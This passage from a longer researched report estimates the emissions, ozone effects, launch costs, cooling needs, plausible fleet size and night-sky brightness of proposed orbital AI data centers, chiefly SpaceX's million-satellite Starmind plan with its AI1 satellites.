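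AI1's published specifications allow a rough check. Launching and burning up two tons at the Starship rate would emit about 69 tons of CO₂e. Making a 150-kilowatt array would add about 92 tons, at the 615 kilograms per kilowatt that Ohs and colleagues use. The satellite's chips would use about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours over five years. Total emissions would therefore be roughly 31 grams per kilowatt-hour, about the same as solar power with batteries on the ground and a tenth of the US grid's figure. The estimate leaves out emissions from making the radiators, battery and frame, and it relies on SpaceX's own figures for mass and power.

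AI1 does well in this calculation because it weighs only about 17 kilograms for each kilowatt its chips draw. *Tether-Based Architecture* assumes just five kilograms per kilowatt, with a 10-kilogram satellite that supplies two kilowatts. Launching that satellite would release about 330 kilograms of CO₂ with Starship or 630 with Falcon 9, while the same computing on gas power would release about 8,000 kilograms a year. The paper concludes that the ground data center would emit about ten times as much over five years. Its numbers imply an even larger gap, but they include only direct emissions, not those from manufacturing or re-entry.

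A longer life would also help, because most of an orbital data center's emissions come from making and launching it. If AI1 lasted ten years instead of five, its 31 grams would fall to about 15. Feilden and colleagues assume a life of at least ten years and a modular design that lets the operator replace old chips. Without such replacements, an operator would have to keep using outdated chips or produce more emissions by building and launching a new satellite.

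Orbit has a clearer advantage for processing data that satellites collect themselves. A satellite that photographs Earth can discard cloudy images before sending the rest down. Ohs and colleagues consider data that must pass through one other satellite to reach the ground. They find that processing it in orbit emits less than processing it on the ground if this shrinks the data to half its size or less when the hardware is launched on Falcon 9, or to 70 percent or less on Starship. Most AI work starts with data on the ground, so it would not benefit from this reduction.

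### Soot in the stratosphere

CO₂e figures leave out some of the pollution. Ohs and colleagues do not model soot, and they exclude aluminum oxide from satellites burning up in the atmosphere because they have no reliable way to express its effect as an amount of CO₂. Both can affect the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometers up and contains most of the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light.

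Rockets that burn kerosene, such as Falcon 9, burn it incompletely and release some of the resulting soot directly into the stratosphere. Near the ground, rain washes soot out of the air within days or weeks, but it does not rain in the stratosphere, so soot can stay there for years. The dark particles absorb sunlight and heat the air around them, which speeds up some of the reactions that destroy ozone. The heating can also change the winds that carry ozone from the tropics, where most of it forms, toward the poles. Because the soot keeps some sunlight from reaching the ground, it can warm the stratosphere while slightly cooling the surface, which is one reason a CO₂ figure is a poor measure of its effects.

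The Space Review names three main sources of rocket pollution in the upper atmosphere: solid-fuel motors, kerosene and similar fuels, and upper stages that burn up after one use. Starship is meant to avoid all three. It burns methane, which generally produces less soot than kerosene, and both of its stages are reusable. SpaceX therefore has good reason to expect less pollution per ton launched.

The number of launches could outweigh that improvement. If each satellite lasted five years, keeping a million in orbit would require launching 400,000 tons a year. At 150 tons per flight, that is about 2,700 Starship launches a year, or more than seven a day, and together they would burn 2.7 million tons of methane a year. The University College London estimate that launch pollution would rise more than 150-fold reflects traffic on this scale.

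### Metal from burning satellites

Satellites launched on reusable rockets still pollute the atmosphere when they re-enter. Friction and compressed air heat a satellite until much of it melts and vaporizes, high above the ozone layer. Its aluminum combines with oxygen to form tiny particles of alumina, which drift down into the stratosphere over years or even decades.

Alumina particles can harm ozone indirectly. The stratosphere still contains chlorine from refrigerants and spray-can propellants that countries have since phased out, mostly in compounds that do not react with ozone. On the surface of a particle, these compounds can react with each other and release chlorine in a more active form. Sunlight splits this chlorine into single atoms, and each atom can destroy many ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a compound again. The reactions do not use up the alumina, so the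 same particle can keep enabling them for as long as it stays in the stratosphere.

The nitrogen oxides from re-entry can also destroy ozone. A molecule of nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from ozone, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. Ohs and colleagues assume that each kilogram of re-entering material produces 0.4 kilograms of nitrogen oxides.

If its satellites lasted five years each, Starmind at full size would send about 550 of them a day back into the atmosphere, or 400,000 tons a year. At the Saarland rate, that would produce 160,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The amount of alumina depends on how much aluminum the satellites contain and how much of it vaporizes. If aluminum made up a quarter of their mass and all of it burned, they would produce about 190,000 tons of alumina a year.

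Scientists do not yet know how much ozone this would destroy. SpaceX cites two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of re-entering spacecraft negligible compared with other human activities. It also cites a 2022 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which put the effect of rocket launches on total stratospheric ozone at "much less than 0.1%". The FCC was already citing the European studies in 2022, so all this evidence predates the plans for a million satellites. If an effect of 0.01% grew 150-fold, it would reach 1.5%. The true effect may not grow in proportion, but a small effect today is weak evidence that the effect would stay small with 60 times as many satellites as are now active.

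Independent researchers are more worried than SpaceX, but also unsure. In an *Energy Research & Social Science* paper quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Howson describes the effects of burning satellites as "not well understood" but likely to add to ozone depletion. *Space Sustainability* (2026), a review from October, calls the effects of launches and re-entries on the upper atmosphere "still poorly constrained".

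SpaceX acknowledges gaps in the science of how satellites burn up. It told the FCC that it would start with far fewer satellites than the license allows, measure the effects and make any necessary changes before expanding. It also offered to time some re-entries so scientists could observe them. This plan is close to the slow deployment Sandalow recommends, but in its filing SpaceX does not name a level of ozone loss or pollution at which it would stop.

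In Starcloud's paper, Feilden and colleagues suggest that a reusable rocket could avoid some of the pollution by bringing old computing modules home in its cargo bay instead of letting them burn up. That would be difficult for a million satellites in many different orbits. If the satellites burn up instead, a phased deployment would give only late warning of a problem, because alumina can take years to reach the ozone layer. By the time instruments detected the problem, particles from later re-entries would already be on their way down, and every satellite still in orbit would add more when it burned up.

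## How many of the satellites will fly

The four American applications add up to about 1.16 million satellites, and many people in the space and AI industries doubt that companies will launch more than a small fraction of them. Caleb Henry of Quilty Space told Novelly that people are "tallying paper filings as if they are substantive and real". Henry thinks companies ask for a high number because they "don't want to have to bump the number higher up later on". An applicant loses little by asking for more satellites than it needs. If it asks for too few, it has to go back to the regulator and face its rivals' objections again just as its business takes off. The FCC normally sets deadlines for deployment, which gives applicants some reason not to ask for too many.

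For stargazers, the number to watch is about 190,000, the fleet at 600 kilometers that could match the visible stars well above the horizon.

### Doubts from competitors, and the replies

Amazon, whose internet satellites compete with Starlink, has argued that launching the million satellites would take SpaceX "centuries". That is correct at today's launch rate. SpaceX made 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to Giella. A Falcon 9 that lifts 17.5 tons could carry eight two-ton AI1 satellites, so 165 flights would put up 1,320 a year, and a million would take about 760 years. SpaceX would never reach a million at that rate, because satellites wear out. If each lasted five years, the fleet would stop growing at about 6,600, because old satellites would fail as fast as new ones arrived.

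Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has ridiculed orbital data centers. Futurism's *Crunching Numbers in Space* reports that he said at a conference that "we're simply 'not there yet'". Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in November that such data centers were "highly unlikely" to be practical or economically feasible in the next decade or two. He blamed "relatively infrequent and expensive" rocket launches.

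These critics all compete with Musk's companies, but SpaceX also has a financial interest in how people judge its plans. It sold shares to the public for the first time in June 2026, and orbital data centers featured prominently in its pitch to investors. *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (Tokos, 2026) warns that space companies may offer the "illusion of a solution" to justify high stock valuations. Tokos wrote it for the Brookings Institution, a think tank whose donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

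Starlink is the best precedent. SpaceX sought approval for 42,000 Starlink satellites and has about 11,000 in orbit, or 26 percent, more than seven years after the first launches. The same share of Starmind's million satellites would be about 260,000, still enough to outnumber the visible stars if most of them were bright. This is only a rough guide because Starlink is still growing and an orbital data center is a different business.

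Supporters can point out that Starlink is nevertheless the largest fleet ever built. SpaceX also increased its launch rate more than sixfold in five years, from 25 launches in 2020. Ariel Ekblaw, head of the Aurelia Institute, a space architecture group, told Giella that data centers in orbit are "not a slam dunk" but that the challenges are "not insurmountable", given how much money Musk and Bezos plan to spend. Musk is much more confident, and Forethought quotes his prediction that "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space" within two or three years.

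The ICEF researchers urge caution but take the technology seriously. According to Giella, they conclude that it will arrive within years, not decades, and that companies may accept some losses at first to gain experience.

### Launch price

Electricity and cooling make up most of the annual operating budget of a data center on the ground, according to the consultancy Bain. In orbit they cost very little once the satellite is working, so the operator replaces a yearly expense with a large upfront one. Whether this is worthwhile depends mainly on the price of a launch.

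Forethought modeled this tradeoff for several scenarios and puts today's launch price at roughly $1,500 per kilogram. At about $250, solar power in orbit would cost the same as round-the-clock off-grid power on the ground. At about $100, a whole orbital data center could compete with an optimistic plan for one on the ground, if the orbital servers and cooling system also became somewhat lighter. At $50, power in orbit would cost $25 to $45 per megawatt-hour, less than any source now available on the ground.

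Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram is within this range. Its 2025 study by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that launching data centers could be cost-effective at that price, according to the encyclopedia article *Space-based data center*.

The table applies these prices to AI1, assuming a mass of two tons and 5.3 million kilowatt-hours of computing over five years. The last column gives the yearly cost of launching 200,000 replacements for a fleet of one million. The figures exclude the cost of building the satellites.

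| Launch price per kg | What the price would mean | Launching one AI1 | Launch cost per kWh | Launching replacements, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | Roughly today's price | $3 million | 57 cents | $600 billion |
| $250 | Parity with off-grid power on the ground | $500,000 | 10 cents | $100 billion |
| $200 | Google's threshold | $400,000 | 8 cents | $80 billion |
| $100 | Competitive with an optimistic plan on the ground | $200,000 | 4 cents | $40 billion |
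| $50 | Cheaper than any current power source on the ground | $100,000 | 2 cents | $20 billion |

Forethought and the skeptics disagree more about when the price will fall than about how far it must fall. A critic quoted by Futurism also uses the $200 threshold, calls it a "sevenfold reduction from current levels", and does not expect it until the mid-2030s. Forethought wrote in May 2026 that orbital data centers could become competitive within three to five years if Starship's development stayed on schedule. Its forecast depends almost entirely on whether SpaceX can reuse Starship as reliably as it reuses Falcon. Starship had flown only 11 times by early 2026, and Forethought considers rival rockets years behind.

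SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost, while Starcloud has to pay whatever price SpaceX or another launch company sets. A fall in SpaceX's costs might therefore speed up Starmind without helping the other applicants much.

Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts the cost of an orbital data center, excluding its computing hardware, at about $75 per watt, compared with $17 for one on the ground. The rocket accounts for most of the difference. At $75 per watt, Starmind's 120 gigawatts would cost $9 trillion. Forethought cites a McKinsey estimate of up to $7 trillion for the world's data center buildout to 2030.

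Orbital data centers are also at a disadvantage because failed chips can't be replaced as they are on the ground, so the panels and radiators that served them go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips fail each year, which would leave 62 percent working after five years (0.91⁵). To maintain a fixed amount of computing, an operator would have to launch more satellites.

Cheap launches also create a large market for orbital data centers only if those on the ground can't meet demand. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that orbital data centers make sense if demand for AI well exceeds what power suppliers on the ground can support, and if radiators, solar arrays and launches all become much cheaper. Local votes against data centers make the first condition more likely, but companies can still build gas plants, solar farms and batteries off the grid.

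### Cooling

Many skeptics see heat as the harder problem. A flat radiator gives off heat from both faces, so the area it needs to shed P watts is at least

A = P / (2σT⁴).

At 20 °C (293 kelvin), each face of a radiator emits at most 419 watts per square meter, or 837 for both. Radiating one megawatt would therefore take about 1,200 square meters with an ideal radiator, and more with a real one. *The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (Pan, 2026) cites Starcloud's estimate of 633 watts per square meter, which would require about 1,600 square meters, roughly the area of a hockey rink. Forethought's model gave the same 633 watts until a reader pointed out that it understated the infrared radiation from Earth. The corrected figure is 585 watts, which would require about 1,700 square meters.

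Based on SpaceX's figures, AI1 has about 200 square meters for radiators in addition to its solar panels. By the same method, radiators of that size could shed its peak of 150 kilowatts at around 35 °C.

The radiators' weight is a bigger problem than their area. Pan uses the International Space Station as a guide. Its radiators weigh about seven tons and shed 70 kilowatts. Similar radiators for one megawatt would weigh 100 tons, about ten times as much as the computing racks they cooled. At the same ratio, AI1's radiators would weigh 15 tons, although SpaceX's figures put the whole satellite at about two.

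Forethought expects far lighter radiators, which would shed 170 to 360 watts per kilogram. AI1 would then need 0.4 to 0.9 tons of them. Much of the improvement comes from running the radiators at 40 °C, where a surface radiates 3.3 times as much heat as it does at −40 °C, the temperature of the station's radiators. Carbon fiber would also cut the weight from 14–17 kilograms per square meter to 2.4. Engineers have demonstrated each of these improvements separately, but nobody has flown them together on the scale of an orbital data center. If they work, Forethought estimates that cooling would make up only 2 to 5 percent of a data center's total cost.

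Raising the chips' absolute temperature by 20 percent, as Musk has suggested, would also help by roughly halving the radiator area. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of that temperature, and 1.2⁴ is about 2.1. Pan objects that this would make the chips 50 to 70 °C hotter, which is more than today's chips can withstand.

Some of the most daunting estimates are for a data center built as a single structure rather than as many satellites. Tokos cites a calculation that one would need 2.15 million square feet (200,000 square meters) of radiators, which could shed about 120 megawatts, the peak output of some 800 AI1 satellites. Dividing the work among satellites shortens the distance heat has to travel to a radiator, but chips on different satellites then have to exchange data by laser. Forethought expects the limits of these links to confine orbital data centers at first to running finished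 AI models, known as inference, rather than training new ones.

Cooling therefore mainly affects how much each satellite weighs, and so how many a rocket can carry. It doesn't limit the total number of satellites.

### Launch rate

Even if launches become cheap, the number of launches could limit the fleet's size. Giella reports that the ICEF researchers estimate a fleet able to handle 10 percent of projected AI demand in 2030 would need at least 700 launches of Starship-sized rockets a year, or about two a day.

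The fleet that a given launch rate can sustain is

fleet = launches per year × satellites per launch × lifetime in years.

A Starship carrying 150 tons could lift 75 AI1 satellites, if they fit inside. Launching a million would take about 13,300 flights, and replacing them every five years would take about 2,700 a year. Deploying them more slowly wouldn't avoid the replacement flights, because a lower launch rate can sustain only a smaller fleet.

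| Starship launches per year | Satellites sustained | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19,000 | 2.3 GW |
| 165 (SpaceX's total for all rockets in 2025) | 62,000 | 7.4 GW |
| 700 (ICEF's estimate for 10% of 2030 demand) | 260,000 | 32 GW |
| 2,700 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

These figures are favorable to SpaceX. If AI1 weighed four tons instead of two, each fleet would be half as large. If operators replaced satellites after three years because the chips were outdated, maintaining a million satellites would require 4,400 launches a year. A ten-year life would cut that to 1,300.

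McKinsey expects data centers to need 171 to 219 gigawatts in 2030, and AI1 satellites could supply a tenth of that with about 380 to 490 launches a year. ICEF's estimate appears to rest on less favorable assumptions, probably heavier satellites, shorter satellite lives or higher demand.

Limited room in the dawn-dusk orbit could also restrict how many satellites fly. RCR Wireless' *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (2026) calculates that one circular path about 700 kilometers up, roughly 44,000 kilometers around, would fit about 290 satellites spaced 150 kilometers apart, 880 at 50 kilometers, or 4,400 at 10 kilometers. Thirty such paths would hold between about 9,000 and 130,000 satellites, compared with the 600,000 or so in SpaceX's planned rings. SpaceX could use a wider range of altitudes, and Google's tight clusters would fit more satellites into the same space.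 But the hundreds of thousands in the SpaceX filing would have to fly much closer together than RCR Wireless assumes.

Forethought thinks that by the time Starship can fly often enough, chip production could limit how many satellites companies can launch. Companies would also have to decide whether to send scarce chips into orbit or install them on the ground, where technicians can repair and replace the hardware around them.

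### What companies have launched and spent

Only small tests have flown so far. Starcloud's single-chip satellite, Starcloud-1, was one of the first. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's language model Qwen3 in orbit. In October 2026, Google and the satellite company Planet Labs launched the first prototype for Project Suncatcher, Google's plan for AI computing in space, on a SpaceX rocket. The prototype is testing whether Google's chips can survive launch, radiation and extreme temperatures, according to The Express Tribune's *Google picks Bezos' Blue Origin to launch AI computing satellites in 2029* (2026).

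Google's next step is a launch planned for the first quarter of 2029, when Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket is to carry several Suncatcher satellites, each with about as much computing power as one rack of servers. Blue Origin has had its own delays, including a launchpad explosion in May 2026. Google's launch announcement, *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch* (Beals, 2026), calls the project a "long-term moonshot". In *Can data centers close the case for space-based solar power?*, Foust (2026) expects it to be years before a significant amount of computing moves to space, and notes that Google has not yet filed plans for a constellation.

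In July 2026 Musk said that SpaceX would launch its first AI satellite within a year and deploy them on a large scale by 2028. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, says the first will fly in 2027. But Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office doesn't expect space data centers large enough to replace big ones on the ground until the mid-2030s.

Investment is rising fast but is still small. Quilty Space counted $1.11 billion for 2026 up to mid-November, more than five times the 2025 total. D.E. Rising (2026) reports in the newsletter The Standard Dispatch & Mail that Starcloud raised $170 million in March and another $250 million in August. If Quilty Space counts both amounts, Starcloud accounts for more than a third of the 2026 figure. The start-up is spending part of its money on a factory in Washington state for its third model, Starcloud-3.

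At Futurum Group's $75 per watt, an AI1 would cost $9 million before its computing hardware, so $1.11 billion would pay for about 120 of them. SpaceX has far more to spend, since its share sale in June raised about $75 billion, judging by the number of shares and the price in Tokos's article. If it spent all of that on Starmind, it could build and launch about 8,300 satellites at the same cost per satellite, again without their chips. A larger fleet would need a lower launch price, income from the first satellites, or new investors.

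### A fleet of tens of thousands

SpaceX's launches grew by about 46 percent a year between 2020 and 2025. If Starship makes 25 flights in 2027, a large step up from its record so far, and its flights then increase at the same rate, it would make about 165 flights in 2032 and 510 in 2035. If half of them carried 75 AI1 satellites each, and each satellite lasted five years, Starmind would have about 17,000 satellites at the end of 2032 and 52,000 at the end of 2035. It would pass 190,000 around 2039. Even if every flight carried data centers, the fleet would not reach a million until about 2041, when SpaceX would be making nearly 5,000 launches a year.

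This path rests on optimistic assumptions about Starship but fits several independent forecasts. Forethought thinks orbital data centers are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but finds it credible that much of the new capacity added in the 2030s could go into orbit. The consultancy BCG expects satellites to capture 10 to 15 percent of the AI data center market by 2040. That share of the power McKinsey expects data centers to need in 2030 would require roughly 140,000 to 270,000 satellites like AI1, and more if demand kept growing.

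Other fleets would add to the total. *Space-based data center* reports that China has announced a constellation of 200,000 satellites, although that figure deserves the same skepticism as the American ones. Forethought's forecast assumes no transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Such AI might speed up the move to orbit, or delay it if companies rushed to burn more gas on the ground first.

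If Starship becomes cheap and reliable, there will most likely be a few hundred to a few thousand orbital data centers by 2030 and tens of thousands by the mid-2030s. If launch prices stay near today's level, the fleets will probably remain much smaller. To put up a million satellites before 2040, SpaceX would have to expand its launches faster than it did with Falcon 9 and keep doing so for more than a decade. Even 50,000 satellites at 600 kilometers could outnumber the visible stars across the whole sky, if they were sunlit and bright enough to see.

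## How bright each satellite would be, and whether it can be dimmed

A satellite's brightness depends on its area, its distance and the share of sunlight it reflects toward the observer. Companies have published rough figures for area and altitude, so most of the disagreement is about the share of sunlight reflected.

### From area to magnitude

Imagine a perfectly white, matte screen as large as the satellite, facing both the Sun and the observer. It absorbs nothing and spreads the sunlight over a whole hemisphere, most strongly straight ahead. A real satellite sends down only a share f of what that screen would. Its magnitude is then

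m = −26.74 − 2.5 × log₁₀(A × f / (π × d²)),

where −26.74 is the Sun's magnitude, A is the satellite's area in square meters and d is its distance in meters.

For a satellite of 500 square meters, 800 kilometers overhead, with a share f of 1 percent, A × f is 5 square meters and π × d² is about 2 × 10¹² square meters. The satellite therefore appears about 2.5 × 10⁻¹² times as bright as the Sun, or 29 magnitudes fainter. This puts it at about magnitude 2.3, similar to most stars in the Big Dipper. Air dims it by about 0.15 magnitudes overhead and more near the horizon.

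To bring the same satellite to magnitude 7.3, its operator would have to cut the share a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent. Its hundreds of square meters of panels and radiators would then send down no more light than a white sheet of letter-size paper at that distance, facing both the Sun and the observer, which would be about magnitude 7.

### Where the limit of magnitude 7 comes from

Above 550 kilometers, the IAU's brightness limit of magnitude 7 becomes 7 + 2.5 × log₁₀(altitude / 550 km), which gives 7.1 at 600 kilometers, 7.4 at 800 and 8.3 at 1,800. The permitted brightness halves each time the altitude doubles, because higher satellites move more slowly across a telescope's detector.

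Doubling the altitude makes a satellite 1.5 magnitudes fainter but tightens the brightness limit by only 0.75 magnitudes, so a higher satellite can meet the limit more easily.

Astronomers chose magnitude 7 to protect cameras as well as the naked eye. Bright satellite trails are a particular problem for the camera at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new survey telescope in Chile. Each of the camera's detectors has 16 sections, and a bright trail in one section can produce false copies in others. The American Astronomical Society (2026), the main US organization of professional astronomers, told the FCC that these "ghost" images could spoil more than ten times the area of the trail. It added that a modest number of satellites at magnitude 7 is unlikely to do irreparable harm, but that this level was never meant to be safe for hundreds of thousands.

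### How bright Starlink satellites are today

SpaceX has worked on dimming its satellites for longer than any other large operator, but most of them are still brighter than the limit. *Satellite Constellations Exceed the Limits of Acceptable Brightness Established by the IAU* (2025), by Anthony Mallama and Richard Cole, gives average magnitudes for the Starlink Mini, the current generation. The third column adjusts each average to a distance of 1,000 kilometers to make designs easier to compare. The last column compares the unadjusted averages in the second column with the limit of magnitude 7.

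| Starlink version and altitude | Average magnitude as seen | Average at 1,000 km distance | Brightness relative to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini, 550 km | 6.36 | 7.22 | 1.8 times |
| Mini, 485 km | 6.24 | 7.15 | 2.0 times |
| Mini, 450 km | 5.97 | 7.15 | 2.6 times |
| Mini Direct-to-Cell, 350 km | 5.16 | 6.47 | 5.4 times |

These figures look worse than those of Rayworth and colleagues, who found that Starlink satellites exceed the limit on about a quarter of passes. But they counted every geometrically possible pass, while the table gives averages for satellites that someone observed.

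The Minis are still a success for SpaceX. They are more than four times as large as the first generation, yet those at 550 kilometers are fainter than every earlier model at the same distance. A Mini has about 105 square meters of solar panels. For a magnitude of 7.22 at 1,000 kilometers, the formula gives a share of 0.08 percent, compared with 1 percent in the worked example.

An 800-square-meter AI1 satellite that reflected the same share of sunlight as a Mini would be about magnitude 4.5 when 800 kilometers overhead, easy to see from the countryside. To meet the limit of 7.4, SpaceX would have to make each square meter about 14 times dimmer than on a Mini. If the satellite were 1,500 square meters, the larger figure SpaceX gave the FCC in September, each square meter would have to be about 26 times dimmer.

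### What each dimming method did

SpaceX's early VisorSats carried a sunshade that kept sunlight off the underside of the satellite's main body. *Secular Brightness Trends of Starlink and OneWeb Satellites* (2026) analyzes 317,224 measurements of 34 VisorSats and finds that they nonetheless brightened by 0.12 magnitudes a year between 2021 and 2026. At that rate, a satellite would be about 1.7 times as bright at the end of a five-year life as when it was new. A satellite that only just meets the brightness limit at launch may therefore exceed it a few years later. The next model, V1.5, showed a smaller trend that could be due to chance.

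Later Starlinks have a mirror film on the underside instead. From a satellite at 800 kilometers, Earth's edge is about 27 degrees below the horizontal. When a sunlit satellite is over the dark side of the planet, the Sun is between the horizontal and that edge, so its light hits the underside at a shallow angle. A perfectly level mirror would reflect the light at the same shallow angle, past Earth's edge and into space. In practice, the film scatters some light and the satellite is never perfectly level. Any tilt turns the reflected beam by twice as much.

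SpaceX also painted exposed parts black and turned the solar arrays slightly away from the Sun. *Simulated impact on LSST data of Starlink V1.5 and V2 satellites* (2025) models all three measures together. In its simulation of the first hour of a summer night, 0.93 of every thousand V2 satellites that the Rubin telescope imaged were brighter than magnitude 7, compared with 1.2 of every thousand older V1.5 satellites. These rates are hard to reconcile with measured averages brighter than magnitude 7, so the comparison between the two versions is more useful than the rates themselves. The V2 satellites were brightest low in the sky toward the Sun, where mirror-like reflections reach the observer, and nearly overhead, where the satellites are closest.

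The effect of turning a satellite is clearest for the Direct-to-Cell version, which connects to ordinary phones. *Characterization of Starlink Direct-to-Cell Satellites In Brightness Mitigation Mode* (Mallama, Cole and colleagues, 2025) compares measurements from before and after SpaceX began holding these satellites in dimmer positions. Their average brightness at 1,000 kilometers went from magnitude 5.50 to 6.47, or about 2.4 times fainter, without any change to their hardware. They were still about twice as bright as ordinary Minis at the same distance.

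### Which methods would work on a data center

A visor or mirror film on the chassis would help less on an orbital data center, because the chassis is a small part of its area. Musk said in a June video that apart from AI1's solar panels and radiator, "everything else is pretty small by comparison" (Foust, 2026, *Astronomers fear orbital data centers will interfere with observations*, in the trade publication SpaceNews). SpaceX would have to dim the panels and radiators themselves.

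Solar cells are dark by design, since light they reflect produces no electricity. Manufacturers can add better antireflective coatings, which would make the panels dimmer and increase their power. But panels already reflect only 5 to 20 percent of the light that hits them, and halving that would dim them by just 0.75 magnitudes.

The angle of the panels matters more. A flat panel that faces the Sun directly sends its mirror-like reflection straight back toward the Sun, so none of it reaches the ground. Leaning the panel 20 degrees toward Earth turns the reflection by 40 degrees, which can be enough for it to reach people in darkness. Leaning the panel the other way could avoid this, but at 20 degrees it would reduce the power by about 6 percent. AI1 would lose 9 of its 150 kilowatts unless SpaceX made the array larger.

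Radiators are harder to dim. They need to give off heat without absorbing sunlight, so engineers usually make them white or silvery. In full sunlight, a black radiator would absorb nearly 1,360 watts per square meter, about as much as its two faces together give off at 57 °C, so black paint would make sense only on a radiator that stays out of the Sun.

The best option is to keep the radiators edge-on to the Sun or in the shadow of the panels, which also keeps them cooler. In a dawn-dusk orbit, one side of the satellite could stay in shadow most of the time. But the alignment would have to be very precise, because a white surface reflects so much light. If the radiator stayed flat, a mirror-like finish could instead reflect stray sunlight in one direction, as the film on a Starlink does.

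Operators could also turn their satellites to keep bright flashes away from a particular observatory. *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin Observatory* (Jangid, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) considers this only a partial solution because it doesn't reduce the ordinary scattered light from large surfaces, works for one observatory at a time, and could send more flashes toward other observatories.

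### Predictions for orbital data centers

Published predictions of a typical satellite's brightness range from about magnitude 0 to 6, a factor of 250. The table lists the share of light that each prediction implies, calculated with the formula above.

| Prediction | Satellite | Typical magnitude | Implied share f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boley and colleagues | 800 m², modeled as a matte sphere | About 0 overhead at 800 km | 4% |
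| Tyson | 1,000 m² of panels at 600 km | About 0 | 2% |
| Scaled from today's Minis | 800 m² at 800 km | 4.5 | 0.08% |
| Jangid and colleagues | About 1,700 m² of panels, plus radiators | About 6 | 0.015%, if 1,000 km away |

Boley and colleagues treat each satellite as a matte sphere that reflects 20 percent of the sunlight, which they had found matched the average brightness of Starlinks in 2020 and 2021. They use the sphere as a reference rather than a forecast because they expect any serious dimming effort to do much better. SpaceX would have to cut the brightness of an AI1 at 800 kilometers by a factor of about 700 from this reference to meet the limit.

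Tony Tyson, the Rubin Observatory's chief scientist, presented a similar figure to the US National Academies on 4 June 2026. *Interference with optical astronomy by new bright satellites* (Tyson 2026), his slides for the talk, gives magnitude 0 for a whole satellite with 1,000 square meters of panels, orbiting at 600 kilometers and seen at least 30 degrees above the horizon. Only a few stars are that bright. Tyson doesn't explain in the slides how he arrived at the figure, but it implies that each square meter would send down nearly 30 times as much light as a square meter of a Mini does. The satellite would therefore be dimmed much less than SpaceX already achieves.

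In the most detailed model, Jangid and colleagues calculated how sunlight would reflect from the chassis, solar array and radiator separately, using reflection measurements for Starlink surfaces. They assumed a 400-kilowatt satellite, more than twice AI1's power, with a 110-square-meter white radiator on each face. Over a simulated year, 84 percent of the sunlit trails that crossed Rubin's field of view were brighter than magnitude 7. Most satellites were near magnitude 6, and mirror-like reflections from the arrays reached magnitudes 2 to 4. About 2.5 percent of the trails were brighter than magnitude 2.

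Some of these assumptions make the modeled satellites brighter than an AI1 would be. AI1's array would be about a third the size of the model's, which would make it 1.1 magnitudes fainter if everything else shrank in proportion. That would put a typical AI1 near magnitude 7, still slightly brighter than the limit at its altitude. The model's panels also lean 20 degrees toward Earth, which makes flashes more likely, but SpaceX could choose a different angle. However, AI1 would have about 200 square meters of radiators, nearly twice as much as the model. Jangid and colleagues found that even a 5-degree wobble in an edge-on radiator could clearly affect the brightness.

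The estimate scaled from Minis is probably the best guide for now, because it is based on measurements of satellites that SpaceX has already dimmed. By that estimate, a typical AI1 would be visible to the naked eye under a dark sky but far fainter than Tyson expects. A satellite that always faces the Sun could be fainter than this estimate, as the Jangid model suggests, if its radiators stay out of sunlight.

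### Glints as bright as Venus

Tyson also expects individual satellites to produce glints as bright as Venus, at about magnitude −4. This is plausible even for a satellite that is usually dim. A flat mirror reflects sunlight in a beam that widens by only about half a degree, the apparent width of the Sun. At 600 kilometers, the beam is less than six kilometers across. A perfect mirror only 14 centimeters on a side would look as bright as Venus to anyone inside the beam. The satellite moves at more than seven kilometers per second, so the flash would typically last about a second or less. Real panels flex and scatter light, so their flashes would be weaker but visible over a wider area.

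Tyson writes in one slide that each 270-kilowatt satellite would appear as bright as the full Moon. That cannot be its normal brightness, because even a perfectly white screen of 1,000 square meters at 600 kilometers would reach only about magnitude −4, while the full Moon is near −12.7. A satellite could come close to the Moon's brightness only during a brief mirror-like flash.

### Bright lanes of newly launched satellites

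A satellite can be much brighter before it reaches its working orbit. Operators first release it into a low orbit, where they unfold its panels and test its equipment before raising it higher. Foust reports Tyson's warning that constant launches would make "bright lanes" of these satellites a permanent feature of the sky. In the slides, Tyson assumes 15 new satellites an hour, or about 130,000 a year.

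The Direct-to-Cell satellites are evidence for this concern. SpaceX told Mallama and colleagues that the satellites they first measured were still being tested and were not yet in their dimmer positions. A low orbit makes the problem worse, because a satellite overhead looks about five times as bright at 350 kilometers as it would at 800.

Boley and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of a fleet would be away from its working altitude at any time if satellites took two months to go up, two months to come down and lasted five years. For Starmind at full size, that would be about 70,000 satellites. Some of those coming down might also be out of position or out of control. About 1 percent of Starlink satellites fail in orbit, according to the same study. A failed data center that tumbled would flash repeatedly as its turning panels reflected sunlight. But few may be tumbling at once, since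 SpaceX told the FCC in March that it had only one inactive satellite in orbit.

Tyson's slides also put the combined light of the waiting satellites above that of the full Moon, but that estimate looks too high. At 130,000 launches a year, with each satellite waiting two months, about 22,000 would be in the low orbit at a time, and on average fewer than 600 of them would be above the horizon at any one place. Even at magnitude −1 each, those satellites would together give only 1 or 2 percent of the full Moon's light. The lanes could still be very conspicuous, since each satellite would outshine almost every star.

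SpaceX could reduce the effect by keeping the panels folded for longer or turning them edge-on to the ground during tests. Either would limit power and might slow the tests, but only for a small part of the satellite's life.

### Arrays four kilometers wide

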